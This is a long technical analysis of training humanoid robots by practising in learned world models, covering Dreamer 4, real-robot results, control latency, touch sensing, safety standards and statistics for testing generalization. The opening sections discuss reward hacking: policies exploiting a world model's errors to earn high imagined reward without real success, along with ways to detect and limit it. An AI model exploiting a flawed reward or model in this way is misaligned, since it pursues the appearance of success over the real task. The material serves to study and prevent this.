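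An earlier definition of reward hacking has the same form, except that the environment is fixed and the reward function changes. The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking in the real environment, but the reverse is not always possible.

It also proves that exploitation is nearly unavoidable. Any set of policies that includes every small variation on some policy will contain a reversed pair unless the model ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same score. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

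This sounds worse than it is, because the two policies may differ by a trivial amount and training may never find them. A second result therefore limits how large the reversal can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed ε on both sides if

1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ)

where δ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state, for any state and action. The left side is roughly the number of steps that matter to the policy. At γ = 0.9 it is 10, and the bound on the reversal is about 100δ. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, and the bound is about 10,000δ.

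Dreamer 4's γ of 0.997 gives 333 steps. To rule out reversals larger than a tenth of the maximum possible reward, δ would have to be about 0.0003 or less. Video models that get free fall and friction wrong are far less accurate than this. The bound assumes the worst case and a finite number of states, so a real policy may do much better. Still, it is a reason to keep imagined practice short, and shows that a model with a low average error can still rank two grips in the wrong order.

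### Detecting and limiting exploitation

The most direct check is to run the same policies in the model and on a real robot. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this with three policies and three tasks, including putting a banana in a box. Both world models tested made the tasks look easier than they were. Further training improved one model's ranking of the policies, but each policy had only five attempts per task on the real robot.

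A model can overestimate success without doing much harm. If it adds 20 percentage points to every grip's success rate, training will still choose the right grip. The warning sign is a success rate that keeps rising in the model after it has stopped rising on the robot.

Dreamer 4's main protection is the penalty D for straying from recorded behaviour. Hafner compares it to training chatbots with human feedback, where a similar penalty stops the chatbot from drifting towards strange text that earns a high score from the reward model. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) also keeps the policy close to its starting point and limits how far ahead the world model predicts.

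WoVR shortens the rollouts by starting them near critical moments. For the mug, practice could start just before the fingers close instead of on the other side of the kitchen, so the model would have fewer frames in which to make errors before the grasp. *HaWMPO* (2026) lets the rollout continue but reduces the reward from segments where the predictions look badly wrong, which helps only if the software can recognize those segments.

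None of these measures corrects the world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed world model fails most often in the states a changed policy visits. As the policy improves, it moves away from the situations the model was trained on. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore feeds recordings of the updated policy back into the world model and trains the two in turn.

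Hafner's team tried something similar with Dreamer 4 but left it out of the paper. They let the agent play real Minecraft, trained the world model on the recordings and then resumed practice. After a few rounds, the model became much harder to exploit, and the team could use a much weaker penalty.

The practice is meant to prepare Embo's robots for situations that demonstrations don't cover, but the penalty works against that purpose. If the recordings contain few recoveries, a strong penalty discourages the policy from learning one, and a weak penalty lets it learn a recovery that works only in the model. Recordings of the robot's own failed attempts could reduce both problems. Embo hasn't said whether it will collect such recordings after practice begins.

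### Robots that practised in a learned model

Several groups have trained policies in learned world models and tested them on real robots. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026) each used four tasks on real robots. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that compares seven world models, mostly tests policies in simulation but includes one task on a real robot, lifting a bottle. All three started with policies already trained on demonstrations.

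| Experiment | Real tasks | Before practice | After practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | 43.4% success | 75.1% success |
| *Physical Canvas*, with π0.5 | 4 | 59.1% success | 70.8% success |
| *Physical Canvas*, with a weaker policy | 4 | 11.2% success | 19.1% success |
| *WorldArena 2.0* | 1 | 10% of the task's stages | 25–30% of the task's stages |

In *Achieve What You Imagined*, success on the cup task rose from 33.3% to 83.3%, and the final policy beat π0.5 on all four tasks. Success on the hardest task, pushing a T-shaped block, reached only 48.9%.

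*Physical Canvas* is especially relevant to the wet mug because its world model predicts touch as well as images. A better version of that model also produced better policies. With π0.5, practice in the first version raised average success to 67.5%, and practice in the improved version raised it to 70.8%. But success on the bottle task was lower with the improved version, at 86.6% compared with 90.0%.

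*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* gives stronger evidence that the model's quality matters. It compares two world models, its own WorldSync and the existing Ctrl-World, by training the same starting policies in each with equal amounts of real and imagined experience. Training in WorldSync improved the policy on all four real tasks, with success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than training in Ctrl-World. On packing a box and collecting pens, training in Ctrl-World either didn't help or made the robot worse. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so a 12-point difference is only three trials, but WorldSync did better on all four tasks.

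Training in a learned model can also work better than training in a hand-built simulator. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), policies trained in a world model did significantly better on three of four real tasks than policies trained in the simulator SIMPLER.

*World4RL* (2025) reports the highest success rate on a real robot among these experiments, an average of 93.3% over six tasks with 20 trials each. After the initial data collection, the policies were trained without further use of the real robot. The data for each task included 50 demonstrations, 50 attempts by a partly trained policy and 50 recordings of random movements, so the world model was trained on plenty of failures. But every trial of a task began with the robot and the objects in the same positions, and the policies may still fail when an object starts somewhere else.

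Results in simulation can also be too favourable. World-VLA-Loop reports success rates of 92% to 100% on simulated tasks after practice, but 36.7% and 40.0% on a real robot. In *WorldArena 2.0*, practice in the best learned models raised success on two simulated tasks from 43.75% to 75.00% and from 55.08% to 70.70%. Policies that practised directly in the simulator used for the test still did better. The figures for the learned models are also the best scores reached at any point in training, and a developer without access to the test couldn't reliably identify that point.

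Some developers combine imagined and real practice. *WorldSample* trains a robot on experience generated by a world model as well as on its own real attempts. It averaged 82% success over five tasks, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, a method that practises only on the real robot with human help. Two other methods that use world models reached 64% and 69%. On an insertion task, *WorldSample* reached 95% success with half as many real steps as HIL-SERL. These results suggest that imagined practice can be useful even if it never fully replaces real practice.

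Robots also need a source of rewards to replace Minecraft's event log. *WorldArena 2.0* compares a network trained to recognize success, a general vision-language model used to judge success, and a measure of how closely the scene matches a picture of the goal. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* proposes the last of these, using the distance between compressed versions of the scene and goal images. A goal picture is easy to supply for a new task, but a mug lying loose on the rack may look almost the same as one securely in place.

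Practice seems to help most when the policy already succeeds some of the time. In *Physical Canvas*, the weaker policy improved at handling bottles and blocks, but its success rate stayed at zero on a test tube and a Rubik's Cube. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts from the same starting point and favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing. Embo's finetuning stage would therefore have to produce a policy that sometimes saves a slipping mug before practice could make it reliable.

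## Running the trained model on a humanoid robot

On a real robot, the policy has to act in time. A wet mug that slips from the robot's hand falls about 1.2 centimetres in 50 milliseconds and 18 centimetres in 190 milliseconds. From table height, it reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

### Acting with a policy or planning on the spot

With imagination training, most of the computing happens before the robot is deployed. To act, a system like Dreamer 4 only has to compress the latest camera image and pass it through the world model's network once. The small policy network then turns the result into an action, so the robot doesn't have to generate video.

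Hafner and colleagues' model needs four passes to generate each predicted frame. It runs at 21 frames a second on an H100, so each frame takes about 48 milliseconds and each pass about 12.

Planning takes far more computation. If a robot compared 100 grips by predicting one second of video for each, at 20 frames a second, it would have to generate 2,000 frames for a single decision. At four passes through the model per frame, that is 8,000 passes. A GPU can process many of these predictions at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

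Meta's V-JEPA 2 also plans, but with abstract representations, which take less computation to predict than video. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the robot carries out only the first action of each plan, then takes a new image and plans again. Planning takes about 16 seconds per action on a real robot, according to *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026).

Planning can be much faster on simple problems. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) starts the search from a plan that already leads towards the goal. It took an average of 10.88 milliseconds per plan and succeeded 96.5% of the time on four benchmark tasks, such as pushing a block into position. Planning for a humanoid in a kitchen involves many more joints and possible outcomes.

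DreamZero and similar "world action models", which find actions that lead to one predicted future, fall between the two approaches. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model has to generate that future while the robot is working. A version that generated the video first took 810 milliseconds to choose its actions, while one that skipped the video took 190. They succeeded about equally often on a simulated two-armed benchmark, at 91.3% and 91.8%. But when the researchers removed video prediction from training as well, success fell to 83.8% on the benchmark and to 10% on a real towel-folding task.

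That result suits Embo's plan, in which a model learns from predicting video and a policy then acts. But in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that skipping the prediction of the future lowered performance by less than one percentage point on familiar simulated tasks. The drop was much larger when they changed conditions such as the lighting, camera position or layout, or tested tasks that the model had seen only in videos without recorded actions.

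| What the model does before acting | Delay | Success in changed conditions | Success on tasks seen only on video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skips the future | 62.0 ms | 53.8% | 5.9% |
| Generates the future in full | 286.9 ms | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Makes one pass over a future of pure noise | 74.7 ms | 79.5% | 73.6% |

In the last version, the network receives random noise in place of the future frames and processes it once, without turning it into a picture. That single pass seems to produce the information the robot needs, with about a quarter of the delay. On a real two-armed robot, this version completed a new sorting task 87.8% of the time after training on videos of the task, compared with 10.0% for the version that skipped the future frames.

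Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *iWAM* (2026) also replaces generating the future with one pass through the model, and reports about one-sixth the delay. *GlanceWAM* (2026) reports a 7.8% gain on a kitchen benchmark from imagining the future during the task, which it does only occasionally and in parallel with control so the robot doesn't have to wait.

Embo promises robots that work in unfamiliar situations, but the method of choosing actions that needs the least compute could lose some of the generalization that video pretraining provided. However, the models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison learned by copying demonstrations, and a policy trained in a world model's simulations might lose less.

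### A fast controller under a slower model

At 20 frames a second, the robot has 50 milliseconds to take an image, choose an action and start moving. Balance and contact need much faster corrections. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's 2026 humanoid software, in which a small network adjusts the whole body 1,000 times a second, or 50 times for every decision a 20-frame-a-second policy makes.

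Engineers therefore usually divide the work between a large model, which selects movements based on the scene, and a smaller controller, which carries them out and keeps the robot upright. The large model predicts a series of actions at once, called an action chunk, so the robot can keep moving while it waits for new instructions.

*WB-WAM* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. The model predicts 32 actions from one camera image. The robot carries out the first 20, at a rate of 20 per second, so it uses a new image about once a second. Between images, a controller uses feedback from the robot's joints to track the planned body movements 50 times a second, and another process sends motor commands 500 times a second.

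Other recent systems make different compromises. *Language-Forcing* (2026) and *WholeBodyWAM* (2026) describe world action models for humanoids, and *CLIFT* (2026) adapts Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device.

| System | Time between new sets of actions | What runs underneath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and colleagues | 1 second | Body tracking at 50 Hz (times a second), motor commands at 500 Hz |
| *Language-Forcing* | 0.4 seconds | Movement targets at 50 Hz |
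| *WholeBodyWAM* | About 1.1 seconds | Learned controller for legs and balance |
| *CLIFT* | 1.6 seconds | Learned controller for the whole body |
| Figure | 0.005 seconds | Balance and contact control at 1,000 Hz |

With long chunks, the wet mug can slip just after the G1 takes an image and hit the floor before the next one. The balance controller won't help, because Qin and colleagues send the finger commands straight to the hands.

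Shorter action chunks let the robot respond sooner, but they can make its movements less smooth. In *HALO* (2026), a robot that stopped to compute each new chunk did better with longer ones, because frequent pauses disrupted the coordination between its arms and its moving base. Computing the next chunk while the robot was still moving raised success overall, and a medium chunk length then worked best. The humanoid model in *ω-0* (2026) makes a similar compromise. It predicts 25 actions in each pass, which takes about 0.14 seconds, but the robot carries out only eight before the model uses a new observation to predict again.

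In Dreamer 4's imagined rollouts, the policy chooses a new action at every frame and the action takes effect immediately. If Embo trained a policy like that and then ran it on a robot with a long delay, the policy might rely on reacting faster than the robot can. Embo could avoid this by including the robot's real delays and chunk lengths in the imagined rollouts.

Embo says its architecture can handle "high-frequency motor skills", but hasn't given a rate or said whether a separate controller will keep its robots balanced. If one does, the world model will have to learn how that controller responds to commands as well as how the robot's body moves.

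### Computing on the robot or nearby

A computer on the robot keeps working when the wireless connection fails, but it adds weight and heat and drains the battery. A computer elsewhere can be much more powerful, but every image and command has to travel over a network.

Many research systems use the second option for the large model. *Being-M0.7* (2026), for example, runs its policy for a Unitree G1 on a workstation with one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. *Language-Forcing* measured a 91-millisecond delay on the same type of card, using a compressed model without the part that predicts future images. That delay is almost two frames at 20 frames a second, not counting any network delay.

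Smaller controllers are easier to run on the robot. The one in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) can run 50 times a second on the robot's own Jetson Orin computer or on a PC connected by cable. It also uses timestamps to correct for communication delays.

Dreamer 4 is small by current standards, at two billion parameters, but it reached its published speed on a data-centre GPU. A model pretrained on internet video would probably need to be larger. Embo could train a small policy to copy the large one, or run the large model off the robot and keep balance and emergency reactions on board.

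### What DayDreamer achieved on real robots

The founders' main evidence on physical machines comes from *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), on which Hafner was one of three equal lead authors. The team ran the Dreamer method on four robots without simulators or demonstrations.

| Robot | Task | Training time | Actions per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unitree A1, with four legs | Roll off its back, stand up and walk | 1 hour | 20 |
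| UR5 industrial arm | Move three balls between two bins | 8 hours | 2 |
| XArm, a cheaper arm | Move a soft object between two bins | 10 hours | About 0.5 |
| Sphero Ollie, on wheels | Drive to a fixed goal | 2 hours | 2 |

Each robot collected experience while a separate process trained the world model on it and improved the policy using 16-step rollouts imagined by the model. The A1 rolled over within five minutes and stood up about 20 minutes later. After it learned to walk, the researchers pushed it with a pole, and within ten more minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. With SAC, a standard method that learns without a world model, the robot learned only to roll over in the same time.

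The UR5 moved an average of 2.5 objects a minute and the XArm 3.1. The researchers describe these speeds as close to those of people operating the arms. Two other learning methods they tried on the UR5 only learned to pick up a ball and drop it back in the same bin.

The researchers simplified the tasks. The grippers opened automatically above the correct bin, and the researchers tied the XArm's object to its gripper with a string so that the object wouldn't get stuck in a corner. Someone had to move the A1 when it ran out of floor space. The A1's learning curve comes from a single training run.

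DayDreamer is strong evidence that imagined practice can teach a real machine quickly. But its robots learned online, with their real attempts correcting the world model, and Embo hasn't said it will train this way. Each of the four robots also started from scratch and learned one task in one place. The project didn't test a humanoid, jointed fingers, internet pretraining or a policy that had to work in an unfamiliar room.

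One result shows how hard the last of these could be. The XArm had trained after sunset, and its performance collapsed when sunlight fell across the scene in the morning. It recovered after about five hours of further learning. A robot that works "out of the box" would have to manage without that extra learning, although a model trained on video of millions of sunlit rooms may not need it.

Hafner and colleagues used robot recordings only to test Dreamer 4's predictions and never had the model control a robot arm.

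### Whether a robot can learn dexterity without touch

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were training humanoids on the wrong data. Brooks, whose companies have built robots including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, criticized Figure and Tesla in particular for relying on videos of people at work.

His argument starts with machine learning's successes in speech, images and text. In all three, he says, engineers already knew how to record the right signal and prepare it for a learning system. For example, telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need in order to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

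He then points to how much people depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, the warning a robot needs when it holds a wet mug. In an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. With numb fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long.

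Brooks concludes that visual data alone can't teach human-level dexterity, and expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Readers raised several objections in the comments. One mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity differs greatly from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and identify the objects inside. Another reader argued that a person who learned a task with touch and then lost it is a poor model for a machine that learned without touch from the start, and that such a machine could use other signals, such as vibration or electrical resistance. Brooks did not dispute this, because he was criticizing training with ordinary cameras alone.

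A third objection was that enough video might make up for missing touch, since language models became fluent without seeing or touching the things they describe, despite similar scepticism. But text records nearly everything a model needs to produce more text. Two videos of a hand holding a mug can look identical even though one hand is squeezing twice as hard, and more video won't always reveal the difference.

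The match experiment supports a more moderate conclusion than Brooks's. Vision and the remaining feeling in her hand were enough for the woman to light the match eventually, though slowly and clumsily. Many household jobs need less precision than lighting a match. With a camera and joint readings but no touch sensors, Qin and colleagues' G1 succeeded in 84% of trials across five tasks, including wiping a table and making a bed.

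Developers have started to add touch sensing for finer work. Figure's newer robot has fingertip sensors that can detect forces as small as three grams, and cameras in its palms for objects its head camera can't see. Figure's videos show it unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a single pill from an organizer and pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. The added sensors suggest that Figure, one of the companies Brooks criticized, now agrees that head cameras aren't enough. But Figure gives no success rates and no comparison with the touch sensors turned off, so the videos don't show how much touch contributed.

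In the Physical Canvas experiments, success rates rose after practice in a world model that predicts touch as well as images. But those gains include all the benefits of practice, and the part due to predicting touch could be small.

Embo could put touch sensors on its own robots and add their readings during finetuning. Dreamer 4's tokenizer can accept other inputs alongside images, and DayDreamer's encoder already combined camera images with joint readings. But the internet video would still contain no touch data, so the model would have to learn about grip force from the much smaller set of robot recordings. Brooks's objection is a good reason to expect less from training on internet video for delicate work, but a weaker reason to reject the whole plan.

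### Remembering a long task

Dreamer 4's memory covers 9.6 seconds, much less time than it takes to load a dishwasher. The version trained on robot recordings kept 96 frames, or about 19 seconds at five frames a second. But a robot that received only five frames a second would react slowly to a slipping mug.

In Figure's main demonstration, a robot performs 61 actions in four minutes to unload and reload a dishwasher. Figure says nobody intervened, though The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that this is the company's own claim. A slower part of the software interprets the scene and sets goals such as walking to the dishwasher, so the fast policy doesn't have to plan the whole job.

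A robot can also check some of its progress by looking around the kitchen, for example to see which mugs are already in the rack. But it can't see whether it has put detergent behind a closed flap, or which cupboard it checked a minute ago. A written list of completed steps would solve some of these problems, much as the fixed list of instructions helped Dreamer 4 find diamonds. Extending the model's memory is more flexible, but it adds computation to every decision.

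### Wear, falls and safety standards

Wear changes a robot as it works. Wu and colleagues list wear from many hours of learning as a limitation of DayDreamer, and they filtered out rapid motor commands to protect the A1 robot. Practising inside a world model avoids much of this wear during training, but the robot still wears once it is doing its job. Hands are a particular concern because, according to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

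A humanoid's motors put a lot of energy into its legs to keep it balanced, and if it falls anyway, the legs can swing fast and injure somebody. Brooks warns that small humanoids give a false sense of safety. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy, and he expects the energy to rise by more than that. In a simple fall, the energy is mass × gravity × height, so it rises 8 × 2 = 16 times. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking humanoid, which would be impossible in most kitchens.

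An emergency stop that cuts the power makes an ordinary factory arm safer, but it may make a humanoid collapse onto whoever pressed the button. A safer design might have the robot sit or kneel before cutting the power, if it still has enough control to do so.

Existing standards don't deal with this well. According to a proposal published by the British manufacturing trade body MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must actively balance, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being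 Built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years, so the standard may be ready in mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a project to adopt it as a European standard.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Household robots fall under a different standard, ISO 13482, which ISO is also revising. According to a summary of IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed revision covers identifying hazards and assessing risks but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. The policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee considers this a problem.

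Factories also have the simpler option of keeping people away from the robot. In a reply to Brooks, a commenter apparently from Agility Robotics, the maker of the Digit humanoid, said regulators already accept this arrangement. The commenter expected robots that could safely work beside people in industry within 24 months. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, was doubtful.

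This makes factory and warehouse jobs, which Andreessen Horowitz expects, a more realistic start for Embo than work in homes. Embo could also reduce the danger by using a wheeled base that stays upright without power. It hasn't said whether its humanoids have legs.

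## Testing whether a robot works in places it has never seen

Embo says its training will prepare robots "to work in unfamiliar situations out of the box", but it hasn't defined "unfamiliar" or said how often a robot should succeed. An independent group could test the claim by choosing in advance 30 homes where Embo has never recorded data, and ten tasks for a robot to attempt in each, such as putting a mug in the dishwasher. The robot would work with whatever objects were there, without further training from Embo, and the group would publish the results of all 300 attempts.

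### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers use "unseen" for very different degrees of novelty. In *WLA³* (2026), a robot learned six tasks from demonstrations, then repeated them with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. It succeeded 81.9% of the time, 15.7 percentage points more than π0.5. Because the robot had trained on demonstrations of every task, it would be unfair to compare that score with one from an unfamiliar kitchen.

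*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, the paper on DreamZero, uses a stricter definition of an unseen task. If the training data included folding a red shirt, then folding a black shirt of another size counts as a seen task. Folding socks counts as unseen because it takes different movements.

Telling what is new to a robot gets harder as its training data grows. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5 in *π0.7*, and admit that they couldn't always tell what was new, because related skills might appear in their data under another label. Embo would have the same difficulty with internet video, which could easily include the dishwasher used in a test. Testing in private homes, and with products that went on sale after the training data was collected, would reduce the problem.

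The wording of the instructions also has to stay fixed. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, Physical Intelligence's model had a 5% success rate in an early air-fryer test. The rate rose to 95% after researchers spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. Although the model can reach the higher rate, a customer's results on the first day would be closer to 5%.

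π0.7 can also perform some unfamiliar tasks while a person talks it through each step. Coaching may be a good way to teach a robot, but an attempt that depends on it isn't autonomous. Testers should therefore record spoken advice, remote steering and physical resets separately. They should also count attempts that they stop for safety. In one large benchmark, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, gave such attempts a score of zero.

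Ordinary attempts may include too few slips to measure recovery, so testers should cause some. They could wet a mug or make a drawer stiffer by a fixed amount. *ALOE* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers disturb a garment while a robot folds it. The recovery rate is the number of problems the robot corrects without help, divided by the total number.

Comparing the robot's failure rate in new homes with its rate in familiar ones would show how much of the failure rate comes from unfamiliarity. *π0.5* (2025) made this comparison in mock homes. A model trained in 104 other locations did about as well as one whose training included the test homes. Unfamiliarity was apparently no longer the main obstacle for those household tasks.

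### How many attempts a claim needs

If a robot succeeds in *s* of *n* attempts, its observed success rate is p = s/n. The true rate could be higher or lower. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for it is Wilson's formula, with z = 1.96:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The same 80% success rate can mean very different things:

| Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
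| --- | --- |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 of 25 | 61% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Hafner and colleagues reported that Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 7 of 1,000 Minecraft games, or 0.7%. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4% (95% confidence interval).

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt about a robot's failure rate. A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. So 300 attempts without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At a 1% failure rate, a robot that handled 100 mugs a day would still drop about one a day. In general, after *n* attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence level is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about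 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Small failure rates matter more in long tasks. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the robot finishes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With the 61 actions in Figure's dishwasher demonstration, it would finish only 4% of the time. If the robot instead notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the ten-step task succeeds 97.5% of the time. Tests should therefore score recovery separately.

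These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is unlikely when many take place in one home. A slippery worktop could affect all of them. If *m* is the number of attempts per home and *c* is the correlation between them, the effective number of attempts is about

n / [1 + (m − 1)c]

With c = 0.1, 300 attempts in three homes give about as much information as 28 independent attempts, compared with about 158 if they are spread over 30 homes. When testing whether a robot works in unfamiliar places, adding homes usually helps more than repeating a task in the same one.

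### The best results from developers

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that weren't in its training data, with ten trials of each task in each home. The robots had arms on a wheeled base and spent two to five minutes on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink. The researchers report that the model consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks, but their scores gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%.

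A year later, the company tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. It ran 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, and measured the share of individual instructions that the robot followed correctly. This makes the result look better than a score for whole scenarios would. A robot that followed each instruction 90% of the time would complete a sequence of six only 53% of the time.

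Ai and colleagues say that success rates in their experiments often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and are between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a large two-armed robot, although the training data had no recordings of that robot handling laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators. But the operators steered the robot remotely and had never used it to fold a shirt, so the comparison doesn't show that the model folds as well as a person does by hand.

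Results from workplaces are harder to interpret. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that an earlier model, π0.6, ran a laundry robot autonomously 92% of the time at one cleaning business and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Physical Intelligence describes partnerships with businesses like these as a way to stress-test its models. The 92% figure measures autonomy, not success. If it refers to working time, a person would be helping for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

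DreamZero has some of the strongest results for a world-model system. Its developers tested it in a different part of the world from where they collected the robot data, so both the places and the objects were new. They compared it with two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6.

| Robot and tasks | Attempts per model | DreamZero | Best VLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgiBot G1, familiar tasks | 80 | 62.2% progress | 27.4% progress |
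| AgiBot G1, new tasks | 80 | 39.5% progress | 16.3% progress |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 40 | 49% progress | 33% progress |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 40 | 22.5% success | 12.5% success |

The last two rows come from the same 40 attempts. DreamZero completed nine and GR00T completed five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in progress scores on the AgiBot is more convincing, but those scores could give partial credit without any understanding of the task, since the VLAs often reached for an object whatever the instruction was.

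The comparison with VLAs also has advantages for each side. The VLAs in the table had already learned from thousands of hours of data from other robots, while DreamZero hadn't. But for the AgiBot tests, all the models then trained on about 500 hours of varied recordings that the DreamZero team had collected to suit its own method. For the Franka tests, they trained on DROID, a public dataset that is also very varied. The experiment is good evidence that DreamZero learns better from varied data than VLAs do, but weaker evidence that it would beat a VLA trained on the more repetitive data that VLA developers usually prefer.

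Most of DreamZero's failures came from wrong video predictions, which the robot followed closely. A better video model would probably reduce these failures, which is encouraging for Embo.

### Independent benchmarks

Developers know which tasks suit their robots and can choose those tasks for a test. *RoboArena* (2025) reduces this problem by letting evaluators at different institutions choose the tasks and places, without telling them which policies they are comparing. Its first study included more than 600 of these comparisons among seven policies.

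Nguyen and colleagues used a similar method on a much larger scale. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they compared pairs of systems 5,699 times at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Five of the eight systems were VLAs. The other three were general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) that controlled the robots through a software interface. In this part of the study, no system received training for the specific task.

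No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as opening and closing things or handling cloth. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

Because the systems faced different tasks, the researchers ranked them with a model that estimates each system's ability θ and each task's difficulty β together:

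probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. Success on a hard task therefore counts for more, and a system doesn't fall in the ranking just because it was given difficult tasks.

In 901 direct comparisons, the general models made more progress than the VLAs 394 times and less 265 times, with 242 ties. So Embo will also have to show that its robot brain beats AI models that companies can already rent.

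In another part of the study, the VLAs trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. The best policy then averaged 82.4% success on a low-cost single arm, 84.0% on a Franka arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. The tasks were different too, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference from 13%. But a company that reports 90% success after recording demonstrations in the test room hasn't shown that its robot works without them.

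Even with demonstrations, no policy completed any of the five tasks on the Unitree G1 humanoid. Average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Each policy had 25 attempts per task, and one that fails all 125 probably has a success rate below 2.4%. The robot itself is capable of more, since Qin and colleagues' G1 succeeded in 84% of trials on other tasks. The failures suggest that models that work well on robot arms can't simply be moved to a humanoid, which matters for Embo because it has chosen humanoids.

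The benchmark has weaknesses. MolmoAct2, the best VLA in the tests without task-specific training, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, where some of the benchmark's authors work. For two types of robot, all the VLAs in those tests were also trained on the MolmoAct2 team's data, which may have suited its own model best. Hiding the models' identities from evaluators wouldn't correct for such an advantage. None of the five robot policies tested was a world-model system like the one Embo plans.

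Smaller benchmarks can be easier to check. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) uses a cheap setup that other laboratories can rebuild, and publishes the outcome of every scored attempt as a 1 or a 0, so readers can recalculate every average. One simple policy, ACT, succeeded 18% of the time under familiar conditions and 8% under unfamiliar ones. The researchers tried each variation only once per policy, so small differences mean little.

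### Testing inside a world model

Developers can also test a robot's policy in a world model instead of a real room. The world model starts from a real image and predicts a video of what happens as the policy acts, and a person or an AI model judges whether the video shows success. Developers can repeat this thousands of times without resetting a room.

To check whether such scores are useful, researchers compare them with real ones. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines agreement as a correlation across several policies:

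ρ = Corr(S_real, S_model)

where S_real is a policy's success rate on real robots and S_model is its success rate in the world model. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line.

Some papers report very high correlations between results in a world model and results on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated RoboArena's tests for eight policies inside a world model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Its results had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard and took 100 hours to compute on an H100. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 matching real sessions. But its world model received each policy's full sequence of actions in advance, so the policy never had to react to a wrongly predicted image.

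Other studies found weaker agreement. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy. Its model also predicted roughly how often each kind of failure occurred. In *Physical Canvas*, improving the world model raised the average correlation across four tasks from 0.602 to 0.885.

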